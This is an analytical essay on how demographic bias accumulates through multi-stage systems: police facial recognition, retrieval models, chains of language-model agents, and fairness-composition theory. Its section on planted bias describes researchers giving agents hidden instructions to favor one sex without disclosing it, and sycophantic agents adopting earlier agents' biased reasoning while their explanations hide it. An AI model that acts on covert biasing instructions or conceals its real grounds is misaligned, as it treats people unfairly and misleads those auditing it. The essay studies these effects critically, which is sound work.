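Live facial recognition compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist and alerts officers to a possible match. A false match harms both the passer-by, whom an officer may stop, and the person on the watchlist, whose location the system logs incorrectly.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the system that Essex Police uses. It ran the software on video of 401 volunteers, most of whom had walked through crowds in London or Cardiff ten times each in the summer of 2022. At a threshold of 55, the system recognized Black men on 94% of their walks and white men on 86%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evaluation appears to count an undetected face as a missed match, so the gap could come from detection, matching or both.

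Researchers at the University of Cambridge sent 188 actors past working police cameras in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system was significantly more likely to recognize Black participants than others. Conditions on the day mattered at least as much as race. The recognition rate ranged from 84% on one date to 93% on another, and an unusually large number of Black volunteers attended on the best date. That may account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

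The Cognitec software did the reverse at its strictest setting, where Black people were the least likely to be found. Whether a higher recognition rate counts as a harm depends on who is on the watchlist. Essex Police's watchlists include wanted people, but also people who are missing or at risk, for whom a higher rate is a benefit.

The evidence on false alerts is thinner. Across the laboratory's nearly 4,000 walks, with a watchlist enlarged to 180,000 photographs, the system raised seven false alerts at threshold 55. Three people triggered all of them, and the group averages imply that one Black woman triggered five. Someone who resembles a person on the watchlist will trigger a false alert every time they pass, so the effective sample size is the number of people, not walks. The laboratory called the system equitable at this threshold because the difference between groups wasn't statistically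 significant, but with only three people affected, only a very large difference could have been significant.

At a threshold of 50 there were 21 false alerts, and the differences were significant. With a more realistic watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory's figures imply a false alert for about one in every 375 Black women who walk past. National police guidance suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000.

The Cambridge test points the same way. Four of the six people it misidentified were Black, though only a quarter of the participants were. If errors were random, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. The Cambridge researchers wrote that this was "unlikely to be due to chance alone", according to Wilding and Booth. Yet Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That fairly summarises the laboratory's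 significance test at threshold 55, but not the Cambridge result. Six errors are too few to estimate a ratio, but they are a reason to keep counting misidentifications by race.

Essex Police paused its cameras after the Cambridge study and resumed using them in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* relays a company announcement that the system has since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. At the laboratory's rate for a watchlist of 1,800, that many scans would produce about six false matches. The software may have improved, since the supplier told the force that it had made changes to reduce the disparity.

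### Different answers at different stages

Dutta and Kanungo (2026), in *Governing Demographic Bias Across AI Retrieval Systems*, measured racial bias at three stages of AI retrieval in a law-enforcement setting: representation (how the system encodes each item as numbers), retrieval (which items it selects) and decision ranking (the order in which it presents them). The bias they measured varied from stage to stage, so an audit's result can depend on which stage the auditor measures. They conclude that auditing only the system as a whole is not enough, and that each stage needs its own controls.

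*Auditing and Mitigating Demographic Bias in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems*, a thesis proposal by Dutta (2026), summarizes an experiment with 50 invented police incident reports. Each report had five versions that differed only in the race given, with one version giving none. Dutta ran 20 search queries against every version using six models that encode text, for 30,000 comparisons in total. Adding "white" made no significant difference to how well a report matched a query, but adding "Black", "Asian" or "Hispanic" lowered the match.

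| Model | Average shift in similarity score | Average shift in rank |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.0043 | 7.44 places |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.0063 | 1.82 places |

The first model had the smallest bias of the six in its similarity scores and the largest in its rankings. Someone who audited only the scores would therefore choose the model with the most biased rankings. Scores and rankings can differ in this way when a model gives many reports nearly the same score, because a tiny change in score then moves a report past several others. A shift of seven places matters to an investigator who reads only the first ten results.

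It is again unclear who is harmed when a report about a Black suspect drops out of the top ten. The suspect may escape attention, but the victim's case may go unsolved, or an investigator may miss evidence that clears someone. Dutta expects the bias to compound when a second model reorders the results and a language model summarizes them. The thesis is meant to test this hypothesis, and he says in his proposal that no earlier work has traced bias through all three components.

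### From a candidate to an arrest

UK rules treat a face match as a lead, not as evidence. Two people must check it by eye, and investigators must look for corroboration before they act. The Home Office says these safeguards were in place long before the tests revealed any bias. The safeguards don't always work. In February 2026, Liberty Investigates and the Guardian revealed that police had arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Wilding and Booth recount that the software had confused him with another person of South Asian heritage.

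Police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey after face recognition searches. Grother argues from their cases that a false arrest takes two errors: the algorithm suggests the wrong person, and then someone accepts the suggestion. The first error is more likely with surveillance images, where accuracy is much lower and errors seem to be much more common for some groups, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

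Individual cases like these don't show what share of arrests following a face match are mistaken. Calculating that rate would require counting all such arrests and the mistaken ones, some of which may never come to light. For example, a wrongly arrested man who pleads guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail may never clear his name.

The second error is easy to make because the search has already discarded everyone who looks obviously different. The person at the top of a list drawn from 19 million photographs may resemble the suspect more closely than anyone the officer has met. Grother cites experiments by P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues (2018) and David White and colleagues (2015) as evidence that people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. The 2018 study compared several algorithms with forensic examiners, untrained people with exceptional memories for faces, fingerprint examiners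 and students. Forensic examiners did no better than the people with exceptional memories for faces, and individual performance varied widely within every group.

According to Grother, algorithms are now far better than people at comparing faces, especially when the person is tired, rushed, untrained or looking at faces from an unfamiliar demographic group. If an algorithm suggests more wrong candidates from a minority group, and most officers come from the majority, the officers may be worst at spotting errors in the group where the software makes the most, which would compound the software's bias. People still have the advantage that they can sometimes rule out a candidate for certain by noticing a small feature, such as a scar, that appears in only one of the two pictures. Officers use this advantage when they look for reasons to reject a candidate rather than for confirmation.

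Those experiments measure skill at comparing photographs, not how often police officers accept a wrong candidate from each group when the software has ranked that person first. A pipeline calculation needs that rate, and the National Physical Laboratory left officers' decisions out of all three of its tests.

### The figures missing from an end-to-end estimate

None of these tests followed the same people from the camera to the arrest, so multiplying their error rates would not give an end-to-end figure. Separate tests of the same system can also produce very different results. At a threshold of 55, the Essex system recognized 89% of the people it should have in the laboratory test, but only about half in the Cambridge field test.

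For searches of custody photographs, an estimate would need several figures for each group, all from the same set of cases:

- the share of real security images in which the software finds a usable face
- how often the person in the image is missing from the database
- how often the search then puts forward someone innocent, at the full database size and with the list length that police really use
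- how often the operator and the investigating officer accept that person
- how often acceptance leads to an arrest without independent evidence

The first two depend on whose images police choose to search, and the last two require records of the candidates officers rejected. An arrest log doesn't show whose images were searched or which candidates were rejected.

Bias in live facial recognition is easier to measure, because one police force runs the whole process. Essex Police reviewed the outcomes of its past deployments and found no sign of a disparity after an alert, an intervention or an arrest, though it gives no figures. A comparison that begins at the alert can't detect a difference in who sets one off, just as a study of sentencing can't detect bias in arrests. The force also doesn't routinely record the demographics of its watchlists, because it says it compiles them from crime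 data and intelligence alone. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a group sets off more alerts because more of its members are on the list, because more of them walk past the cameras, or because the software misidentifies them more often.

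## Experiments with pipelines of language-model agents

In most experiments so far, several language-model agents answer the same question about the same people, and each agent receives what others wrote. Nobody is screened out between agents, so these experiments can't show disparities multiplying through selection. They measure whether bias in the answers an agent receives shifts its own answer in the same direction. This effect is c in the earlier model of inherited disparity, and it is positive if the agent adds to the bias and negative if it reduces it.

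### How a chance leaning becomes evidence

Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, explain how bias could grow along a chain of agents that each have little of it. An agent that must choose between nearly identical candidates has no good reason to prefer one, but its answer will still lean slightly one way by chance. It must also justify that answer, so it gives a weak reason, which the next agent receives along with the case. Language models tend to agree with what they receive (sycophancy), so the second agent treats the reason as a fact about the candidate and leans a little further. The third agent then receives two answers that agree, although the second was largely copied from the first.

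A model with no average bias can still react to names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini showed no measurable overall preference between Black-sounding and white-sounding names, but it accepted one application and rejected the other in 1,775 of 24,024 pairs, favoring each group about half the time. In a chain of agents, the next agent would receive each of these arbitrary differences as a finding about the applicant.

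*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) also provides some direct evidence of how a bias passes from one agent to another. The researchers replaced an agent's answer with a sexist one and read the explanations that later agents gave when they abandoned a correct answer. The agents, all running the small model Qwen3-8B, were predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. After the replacement, they dismissed women's capital gains and education that they had previously found sufficient, and accepted evidence about men that they had previously found too weak. Some explicitly rejected the sexist argument but reversed their answer anyway, so an auditor who searched the explanations for mentions of gender would have cleared them.

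Li and colleagues also found that agents given every earlier answer ended up more one-sided than agents given only the previous one, as the mechanism predicts. But a model might also take a firmer position whenever it reconsiders a question, no matter who supplied the earlier answers. A tester could separate the two explanations by having one agent reconsider the case alone several times.

### Chains that grow more decisive

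The main experiment by Li and colleagues used 70 scenarios, including visa applications, job offers and kidney transplants. Each scenario had three candidates of different ages, genders and races. Four agents in a row, all running the same model, each divided 100% among the candidates to show whom they would prioritize, and gave a reason.

The researchers measured how unevenly each agent divided its 100% with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. In the form they calculated, with three candidates, it is two-thirds of the distance between the highest share and the lowest. An even split therefore scores 0, a split of 60, 20 and 20 scores 0.267, and a split of 70, 20 and 10 scores 0.4. Converting their averages back into that distance gives these results for the plain chain:

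| Model | Highest minus lowest share, first agent | Highest minus lowest share, fourth agent | Fourth agent relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 points | 24 points | 1.65 |
| Qwen-Max | 21 points | 32 points | 1.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 points | 58 points | 1.42 |
| GPT-4o | 12 points | 16 points | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 points | 28 points | 1.39 |
| GLM-4v-flash | 23 points | 29 points | 1.29 |
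| Step-1-flash | 10 points | 13 points | 1.22 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 22 points | 18 points | 0.80 |

The choices became more concentrated with seven of the eight models and less so with Gemini-1.5-pro. Giving the agents different professions, such as doctor and lawyer, did not stop the rise. With some models, an agent assigned to criticize earlier answers reduced concentration, but the agent that wrote the final summary usually raised it again.

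The largest increases came from denser networks, in which agents received answers from several others. After four consecutive networks of this kind, concentration had reached about 2.04 times its starting value with GPT-4o-mini, 1.20 times with DeepSeek-R1, and 1.44 times with a mixture of the two. With GPT-4o-mini, most of the rise came in the first network, which took concentration to 1.69 times its starting value, and it barely changed after the second. Growth therefore seems to level off rather than compound. These multiples are a poor guide to which model ends up most one-sided, because concentration grew less with DeepSeek-R1 than with GPT-4o-mini, but DeepSeek-R1 was much more one-sided from the start.

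The concentration of choice grew in this experiment, but concentration is different from a gap between groups. Suppose the last agent gives 90% to the woman in half of the scenarios and 90% to the man in the other half. Concentration is very high, but neither sex has an overall advantage. If the agent instead gives the woman 36% and each other candidate 32% every time, concentration is close to zero, but women have a consistent advantage. Li and colleagues found that a chain running DeepSeek-V3 favored younger people, women and Black people, but they counted only the final agent's choices. The result therefore doesn't show whether the preference grew along the chain or was there from the first agent.

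Some of the concentration may not be bias. In one transplant scenario, the patients are 50, 80 and 90 years old, and a doctor could properly consider how long each would benefit from the kidney. In a job scenario, only one of the three candidates' files mentions a successful diversity program, and the agents cited it as their reason. In a scenario about suspending a user's account, it is unclear whether being "prioritized" makes a person better or worse off.

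The prompts also invited the behavior that the experiment was measuring, by telling agents to consider factors such as age, race and gender when deciding whom to prioritize. In transcripts from a visa scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 40%, 30% and 30% to otherwise equally qualified applicants aged 40, 60 and 90. The researchers then added a sentence saying that young people often accomplish innovative things. The first agent gave the 40-year-old 60%, and the other three gave him 70%. In its explanations, the model wrote that it was following the instructions for the exercise and that the law forbids real visa decisions on such grounds. The added sentence had a larger effect than the chain, since it moved the first agent by 20 points and the later agents added only 10.

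So the experiment supports the mechanism as an explanation for how agents become more certain, but it is weak evidence that chains widen gaps between groups.

### Debates between different models

In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) built 20 systems, each with three different models that debated a case until they agreed or had gone five rounds. Twelve systems predicted whether people in a US data set earned more than $50,000, and eight predicted whether customers of a German bank were a high credit risk. The researchers measured each system's gap between men and women and compared it with the gap for each of its three models working alone.

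On five of the six measures, the median change was a smaller gap. The gap in accuracy shrank by 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data. The gap in the share of actual high earners or high risks that the systems identified shrank by 80% on both datasets. The exception was precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, where the median gap grew by 6% on the income data and 10% on the credit data.

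The rare increases were large. In the worst 5% of comparisons, the accuracy gap grew by at least 38% on income and 45% on credit. In the worst 1% on the income data, the precision gap grew to about ten times that of a model working alone. This last figure is based on very little data, because 12 systems of three models give at most 72 comparisons, and one or two comparisons determine the top 1%. A ratio can also be very large because the model's own gap was close to zero.

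The researchers' main conclusion is that nobody can predict a system's bias from its members. They illustrate it with three systems on the income data, all of which included GPT-4.1:

| Accuracy gap of each member alone | Gap when members revise in response to each other | Gap when members first draft separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
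| 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The first system did worse than its worst member, and the second did better than its best. But the test covered only 488 people. If a third of them were women, as in the full data set, three more errors about women would raise the gap from 0.115 to 0.133, so some of the unpredictability may be due to chance.

Another weakness of the comparison is that models working alone were told not to provide reasoning, while models in the debate had to give a reason. Some of the change may therefore come from making the models explain themselves rather than from the debate. The experiment is still good evidence against assuming that groups of agents generally make bias worse, since bias typically fell.

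### Planting bias in one agent or in all of them

Other researchers put a known bias into an agent and measure how much of it reaches the result. Among these studies, *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the setup closest to a pipeline in which agents have separate jobs. Its agents predicted which students would fail a course. One agent summarized patterns in the data, and a second used the summary to estimate each student's risk. A conventional statistical model with no planted bias also made an estimate. The system used the conventional model's figure if the two estimates agreed on whether the student would fail, and a third agent acted as judge if they disagreed.

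The researchers gave one or more of the agents a hidden instruction to favor female students in borderline cases and not to mention it. Their score adds the fall in female students' predicted failure rate to the rise in male students' rate, both measured against the same pipeline without the instruction. A score of 0.10 means the instruction raised male students' predicted failure rate by ten percentage points relative to female students' rate.

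Wu and colleagues concluded that agents together amplify bias beyond the sum of their separate effects. This can be checked against their figures for the mathematics course, shown below. The middle columns show the sum of the effects when the bias is planted in each agent separately, and the effect when it is planted in all three at once. The last column shows the effect when a single biased agent makes the predictions alone.

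| Model | Sum of the three separate effects | All three agents biased at once | One biased agent, no pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 | 0.387 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 | 0.088 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 | 0.171 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 | 0.290 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.194 | 0.143 | 0.296 |

The joint effect is larger than the sum for Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 but smaller for the other three models, so the general claim is too strong. The excess for GPT-5.4 is 0.033, which is less than its margin of error and could easily be chance. The excess for Gemini 3 is about five times its standard error, by a rough calculation. The margins are wide because the test set held only 79 of the 395 students, so a single changed prediction moves the score in one run by about 0.025.

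The researchers repeated the test on a Portuguese-language course with 649 students. Gemini 3's joint effect there was 0.140 and the sum was 0.113, a difference well within the margin of error, so the one clear case of more-than-additive growth didn't clearly recur. In a simpler pipeline for the mathematics course, with only the summarizing and predicting agents, Gemini 3's joint effect was 0.497, far below the sum of 0.704.

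The design of the pipeline could explain the Gemini 3 result. Suppose the predicting agent and the conventional model normally disagree about 10 students in 100, and a biased predicting agent raises that to 30. An unbiased judge can settle the extra 20 cases on their merits. A biased judge can distort only 10 cases if the predicting agent is unbiased, but 30 if both are biased. The effects multiply because the predicting agent influences how many cases reach the judge, which can happen even if no agent persuades another.

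The last column shows how much the conventional model protected the result. For four of the five models, a pipeline with a bias in every agent produced a smaller effect than one biased agent working alone. When only the predicting agent was biased, including the conventional model and the judge reduced the effect by an average of 74%. This damping comes from the conventional model, which never receives the instruction or the agents' reasons.

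A bias can also persist after the agent that introduced it is removed. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, set up hiring panels of four agents that scored résumés from 1 to 5, read each other's assessments and scored again. They used 200 job-résumé pairs, each in 40 versions that signaled different genders and ethnicities. When they instructed one agent to favor stereotypical candidates, the bias spread to the others and remained after they removed that agent, because its earlier assessments stayed in the record that the panel read. Across three kinds of task, including hiring, the agents' scores drew closer together, moved toward the ends of the scale and then changed less with each round.

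### Whether the shape of the network matters

Chataigner and colleagues tested whether a planted bias spreads further in some arrangements of agents than in others. Five agents running the same model predicted income, reoffending or hospital readmission, with 1,000 cases for each task. The researchers replaced selected answers with "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, and gave a blunt stereotype as the reason. They then compared the later decisions with those from an unaltered run.

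Chains and loops, in which each agent receives only the previous agent's answer, were the most vulnerable. The researchers measured the gap between men and women in how often the system correctly identified cases such as people who earned more than $50,000. With Qwen3-8B, one planted answer in a chain increased that gap by up to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a network where every agent received every other agent's answer and the majority decided, the largest increase was 0.25, with planted answers from four of the five agents.

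The effect of a planted answer usually shrank along the chain, rather than growing, as later agents reconsidered the case. A planted answer therefore had a larger effect near the end. With Gemma-4-26B-A4B, planting it in the first agent changed 17% of later decisions, while planting it in the fourth changed 30% of the final agent's decisions.

One result suggests that a bias is harder to resist once another agent has reworded it. In the loop, the first agent answers again at the end. It changed 14% of its final decisions when the agent just before it gave the planted answer, and 28% when the planted answer came from one step further back, through another agent. The researchers suggest that the first agent could recognize the crude stereotype but not the paraphrase. If so, tests with blatant statements underestimate how easily a subtler bias would spread.

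The models also reacted differently to the planted bias. Qwen3-8B moved toward it. In chains, Gemma-4-12B changed up to 20% of its final decisions without moving consistently toward or away from the bias, so the gap between men and women hardly changed. Gemma-4-26B-A4B moved away from the bias in chains. Some models changed many of their decisions between identical runs with nothing planted, up to 39% on the hospital data, which makes any effect of the planted answer hard to separate from noise.

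These results appear to contradict two other experiments. Li and colleagues often found the steepest rise in concentration in the densest networks. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, also found that density increased bias. They gave agents questions whose right answer was "unknown" and whose other answers relied on a stereotype. With five agents running Llama-3.1-70B, 84% of discussions ended with no agent giving a stereotyped answer when the agents were arranged in a chain, compared with 71% when every agent received every answer.

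The difference probably depends on where the bias starts. When researchers plant it in one agent, the others start without it, and in a dense network they can outvote that agent. When every agent runs the same model and shares the same bias, each extra connection gives an agent more agreement with a mistake it was already inclined to make. A company that builds every stage on one model is in the second situation, so adding reviewers that run the same model may not help.

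Nguyen and colleagues also report that groups of agents usually gave more stereotyped answers than one agent, but their measure exaggerates the difference. It counts a discussion as free of stereotypes only if every agent's final answer is, so even four agents that never communicated would do worse than one unless they always failed on the same questions. The results also depended on the agents' instructions. When GPT-4.1-mini agents had no assigned social group and cooperated, 93.1% of discussions were free of stereotypes, the same as for one agent. When the researchers assigned the agents to rival groups and told them to compete, the figure fell to 26.7%, against 86.4% for a single agent with a group identity. Few designers of a benefits or hiring system would assign agents to rival groups in this way.

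### Models that lean in opposite directions

If the stages of a pipeline run models with opposite biases, those biases could offset each other. The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues measured bias at a single stage, where each model acted as a hiring manager and answered yes or no to applications for 6,006 real entry-level job advertisements. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, a larger gap than the 1.6 points found in a field experiment with large US employers. Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine significantly favored Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B, and four showed no significant gap.

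Some of these gaps would nearly cancel when multiplied as stage ratios. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 91% of all applicants, so its rate for Black-sounding names was about 0.98 times its rate for white-sounding names. GLM-5.1, from 2026, accepted about 65% and favored Black-sounding names by 1.6 points, a ratio of about 1.02. If those ratios held for the applicants who reached each stage, a pipeline using the two models in sequence would have an end-to-end ratio of almost exactly 1.00. Replacing only GPT-3.5-turbo with a model that leans the same way as GLM-5.1 would then create a disparity in favor of Black applicants.

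An offset like this is unlikely in a system built today, because it depends on the one 2023 model in the audit. All 13 newer models leaned toward Black-sounding names or showed no clear preference, so the biases of two used in sequence would usually add up. Gender followed a similar pattern, with GPT-3.5-turbo favoring men by 1.92 points and 10 of the 12 newer models in that test favoring women. Claude 3 Haiku favored women by 5.8 points and accepted only about a quarter of applicants, so men's acceptance rate was about 79% of women's, below the four-fifths threshold at a single stage.

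The audit tested each model alone, but agents that read each other's answers may not keep their separate biases. When Li and colleagues mixed two models, the result fell between the two. Ganesh and colleagues found that mixing models did not prevent the agents from converging or reduce the resulting harms. The models' biases are more likely to offset each other if the stages pass on decisions without their reasons.

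### When amplification is likely

Growth was clearest in cases that gave the agents little information to decide on. The scenarios used by Li and colleagues describe people with nearly the same qualifications, so an earlier agent's reason was often the only new information a later agent received. In the income, reoffending and hospital files, each agent had facts to weigh against the planted answer, and the answer's effect usually shrank along the chain. None of these experiments varied the amount of evidence directly, but the pattern suggests that c depends on it.

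The pipelines reduced bias most when one component worked without access to the agents' answers, as the conventional model did in the student pipeline. Debate among different models reduced bias slightly on some measures and greatly on others, but occasionally increased it by a large amount. The earlier triage study found no measurable change when several agents shared the decision. Dividing a decision among agents therefore does not, by itself, reliably increase or reduce bias.

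Experiments with planted bias measure how much of an agent's bias gets through the pipeline, but not how often agents are biased. The planted biases, such as a hidden instruction to favor women or a statement that women don't earn much, also differ from those in the hiring audit, where the gaps were at most a few points and no explanation accompanied them. Planted bias is a reasonable model of an attack, or of a biased person whose opinion enters the file, but a poorer model of a pipeline in which every stage has the same slight bias.

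Another limit is that all eight models in the main experiment by Li and colleagues date from early 2025 or before, and newer models may be less inclined to agree with what they receive. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) tested 18 models on multiple-choice scenarios and found that newer generations from four developers scored lower on sycophancy than their predecessors. On a scale from 1 to 5 for deference to authority, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1.73 and the later Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.54. If sycophancy drives the amplification, chains of newer models should amplify less. But deferring to an authority in a written scenario may differ from deferring to another agent's analysis. The panels that Ganesh and colleagues tested in October 2026 also ran much newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and still converged.

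## Why stages that pass separately can be unfair together

Suppose an employer gives two tests to 100 applicants from each of two groups and hires everyone who passes both. Each test passes 50 people from group A and 50 from group B. In group A, the same 50 people pass both tests, so the employer hires 50. In group B, the 50 who pass the first test are the 50 who fail the second, so the employer hires nobody. An auditor who checks either test on all the applicants will find the same pass rate for both groups.

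The separate pass rates don't show how many people in a group pass both tests. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) derives the condition for equal final pass rates. Let p and q be a person's chances of passing the first and second tests, and suppose that for any given person the two results are independent. The share of a group that passes both tests is then the group's average of p × q, so the final pass rates are equal only if this average is the same in both groups. Two groups can have the same average p and the same average q but different averages of p × q. In the hiring example, every p and q is 0 or 1, and p × q averages 0.5 in group A and 0 in group B.

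Overlap has the opposite effect when people need only one approval, such as a loan from either of two banks. The share of people who pass both tests plus the share who pass at least one always equals the sum of the two pass rates. If one pass were enough, the employer would hire 50 people from group A and all 100 from group B.

An auditor can avoid this failure by measuring the second test on the people who reach it, where the pass rate is 100% in group A and 0% in group B. Overlap misleads only those who test every stage on the same full set of people, such as a company that runs each component on a standard benchmark.

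### How much overlap matters

The size of the effect depends on how strict the tests are. In this invented example, both groups have the same pass rate at each test, but the correlation between the two results is 0.4 in group A and 0.2 in group B. (At 0, passing one test makes passing the other no more likely. At 1, the same people pass both.)

| Pass rate at each test | Pass both, group A | Pass both, group B | Ratio, B to A | Possible range for any group |
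|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84.6% | 82.8% | 0.98 | 80% to 90% |
| 50% | 35% | 30% | 0.86 | 0% to 50% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 2.8% | 0.61 | 0% to 10% |

If two tests each pass 90% of each group, even the worst possible overlap leaves a ratio of 0.89 between the groups' overall pass rates, which would satisfy the four-fifths rule. But if each test passes only 10%, a moderate difference in correlation between the groups is enough to fail it. Checking each test separately is therefore informative for a routine benefit renewal, but reveals little about a hiring process or police search that keeps only a few people.

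Groups could plausibly differ in this way if a system has worse data about one of them. If speech recognition software transcribes one group's interviews badly, luck plays a larger part in that group's scores. Even if an employer adjusted its cut-offs so that the two groups passed each stage equally often, members of the badly transcribed group would still be less likely to pass both stages. In a fraud check, the same noise would cause more of the group's members to be flagged at least once but fewer to be flagged twice.

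### When stages judge merit differently

A stage satisfies equal opportunity if it passes qualified members of every group at the same rate. A pipeline can violate equal opportunity even if each of its stages satisfies it. This is because the multiplication rule that Bower and colleagues derived holds only if every stage's rate is measured among people qualified for the final outcome and nobody can skip a stage.

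A company that uses résumés to choose whom to interview can break the first condition. Suppose each group has 100 people qualified for a job, and 90 of those in group A but 60 of those in group B have good résumés. The company interviews 80% of the people with good résumés in each group and nobody else, then hires half of the qualified people it interviews. Each stage satisfies equal opportunity by its own standard, but the company hires 36 qualified people from group A and 24 from group B.

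Checking the interview stage on real applicants revealed the problem with overlap, but it doesn't reveal this one, because the auditor still doesn't count job-qualified applicants with poor résumés. Bower and colleagues want the pass rates under the two standards to be as close as possible, but a weaker condition is enough to avoid a gap between groups, which is that the résumé standard excludes the same share of qualified people from each group.

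### Similar people and similar chances

Dwork and Ilvento work mainly with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should have similar chances. Each pair of people has a distance between 0 and 1 that measures how different they are for the task. A stage is individually fair if no two people's chances differ by more than their distance, so two people at distance 0 must have the same chance.

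Two individually fair stages can break this rule together. Suppose two applicants are at distance 0.4, and each stage passes the stronger one with probability 0.9 and the weaker one with probability 0.5. Their chances of passing both stages are 0.81 and 0.25, a gap of 0.56, which is larger than 0.4. In the general proof, if the applicants' chances differ by the full distance D at each stage, the final gap is D multiplied by the sum of the stronger applicant's chance at one stage and the weaker applicant's at the other, here 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.5). The final gap is larger than D whenever that sum is above 1.

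This failure is mild because each stage can add at most its own gap. Two stages can therefore at most double the distance, and two people at distance 0 remain equal however many stages follow. The theorem proves that unfair combinations exist, but not that they are common. In long pipelines, the measure can also miss large relative differences. After nine stages, the two applicants' chances are about 39% and 0.2%, and the gap is back below 0.4. The pipeline counts as fair again, although the stronger applicant is about 200 times as likely to succeed.

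The failure is more serious when the stages are right to use different distances. Dwork and Ilvento describe a university that has admitted ten equally qualified students, two who can pay tuition and eight who need help. If the financial aid office gives each student full aid with the same probability, say 30%, it treats everyone alike, but the two richer students are certain to attend and the other eight each have a 30% chance. An auditor who compares aid offers among admitted students will find no disparity. The gap appears only in enrollment, and closing it requires the aid office to accept academic merit as the standard for the final outcome.

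### Stages that compete for the same people

Stages with different goals can also interfere by competing for the same people. Dwork and Ilvento's main example is a web page with room for one advertisement. Suppose a job advertiser bids half the time for each of two equally qualified people. A grocery service, which always outbids the job advertiser, bids for the first person on 80% of visits and for the second on 20%, because the first buys more groceries. The first person sees the job ad on 10% of visits (0.2 × 0.5) and the second on 40%. If the job advertiser checks only the visits that the grocery service left open, it will find that it treated both people alike.

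Dwork and Ilvento proved that no rule for settling such clashes guarantees fairness for every pair of fair advertisers. Their remedy is to pick one advertiser before anyone bids, using a lottery with the same odds for every visitor, and let only that advertiser decide whether to bid. With even odds, both people in the example see the job ad on 25% of visits. The advertisers don't have to coordinate, but the average number of ads shown per visit falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

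There is evidence that this problem occurs in practice. Dwork and Ilvento cite a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of an ad for careers in science and technology. The advertiser intended the ad to be gender-neutral, but it reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers competed heavily for some demographic groups.

### Where group averages mislead

An advertiser that tries to correct an imbalance between men and women may hide a worse one between new mothers and everyone else. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are qualified for a job, and 40 of the women are new mothers. A household-goods company always outbids the job advertiser for the new mothers. The job advertiser reaches half of everyone else, 50 men and 30 women. It then raises its bids for women until it reaches 50, all from the 60 who are not new mothers. Even an end-to-end audit by sex would find parity, although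 no new mother has seen the ad. Dwork and Ilvento point out that the law may forbid an employer to collect the data on parental status that would reveal the problem.

Comparing group averages can also suggest unfairness when individuals' chances have become more equal. In one group, every student has a 75% chance at each of two colleges. In another, half the students have a 100% chance at each and half have a 50% chance, which also averages 75%. After students apply to both colleges, 93.75% of the first group and 87.5% of the second have a place, so the groups are no longer at parity. But individual chances have moved closer together, from 100%, 75% and 50% to 100%, about 94% and 75%. Dwork and Ilvento regard this breach of parity as a technicality. Someone concerned with each group's share of college places could still object to the six-point gap.

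### Unfair stages that combine fairly

Sometimes a stage looks unfair because it corrects for an earlier one. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, students who make the soccer team can't join the orchestra. Suppose one violinist has a 50% chance of making the soccer team, and an equally good violinist doesn't play soccer. If the orchestra auditions everyone who turns up, the second violinist is twice as likely to get in. To correct this, the orchestra can audition each student who turns up with a probability equal to the lowest chance any student has of turning up, divided by that student's own chance. If the lowest chance is 50%, the soccer player always gets an audition after turning up, and the other violinist gets an audition half the time, so their overall chances are equal.

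An auditor who tests the orchestra by sending it two equally good violinists will report bias, and so will one who studies only the students who turn up. An auditor will find the orchestra fair only if the count starts before the soccer tryouts. The same conflict between audit results arose with the corrected foster care threshold in Michigan.

The orchestra's correction works only if the orchestra knows every student's chance of reaching it and none of those chances is zero. If one student had only a 1% chance of being free, the orchestra would have to reduce everyone's chance of a hearing to 1%. Many AI pipelines couldn't use this method, because a filter that always rejects a certain kind of file gives people with such files no chance of reaching the next stage.

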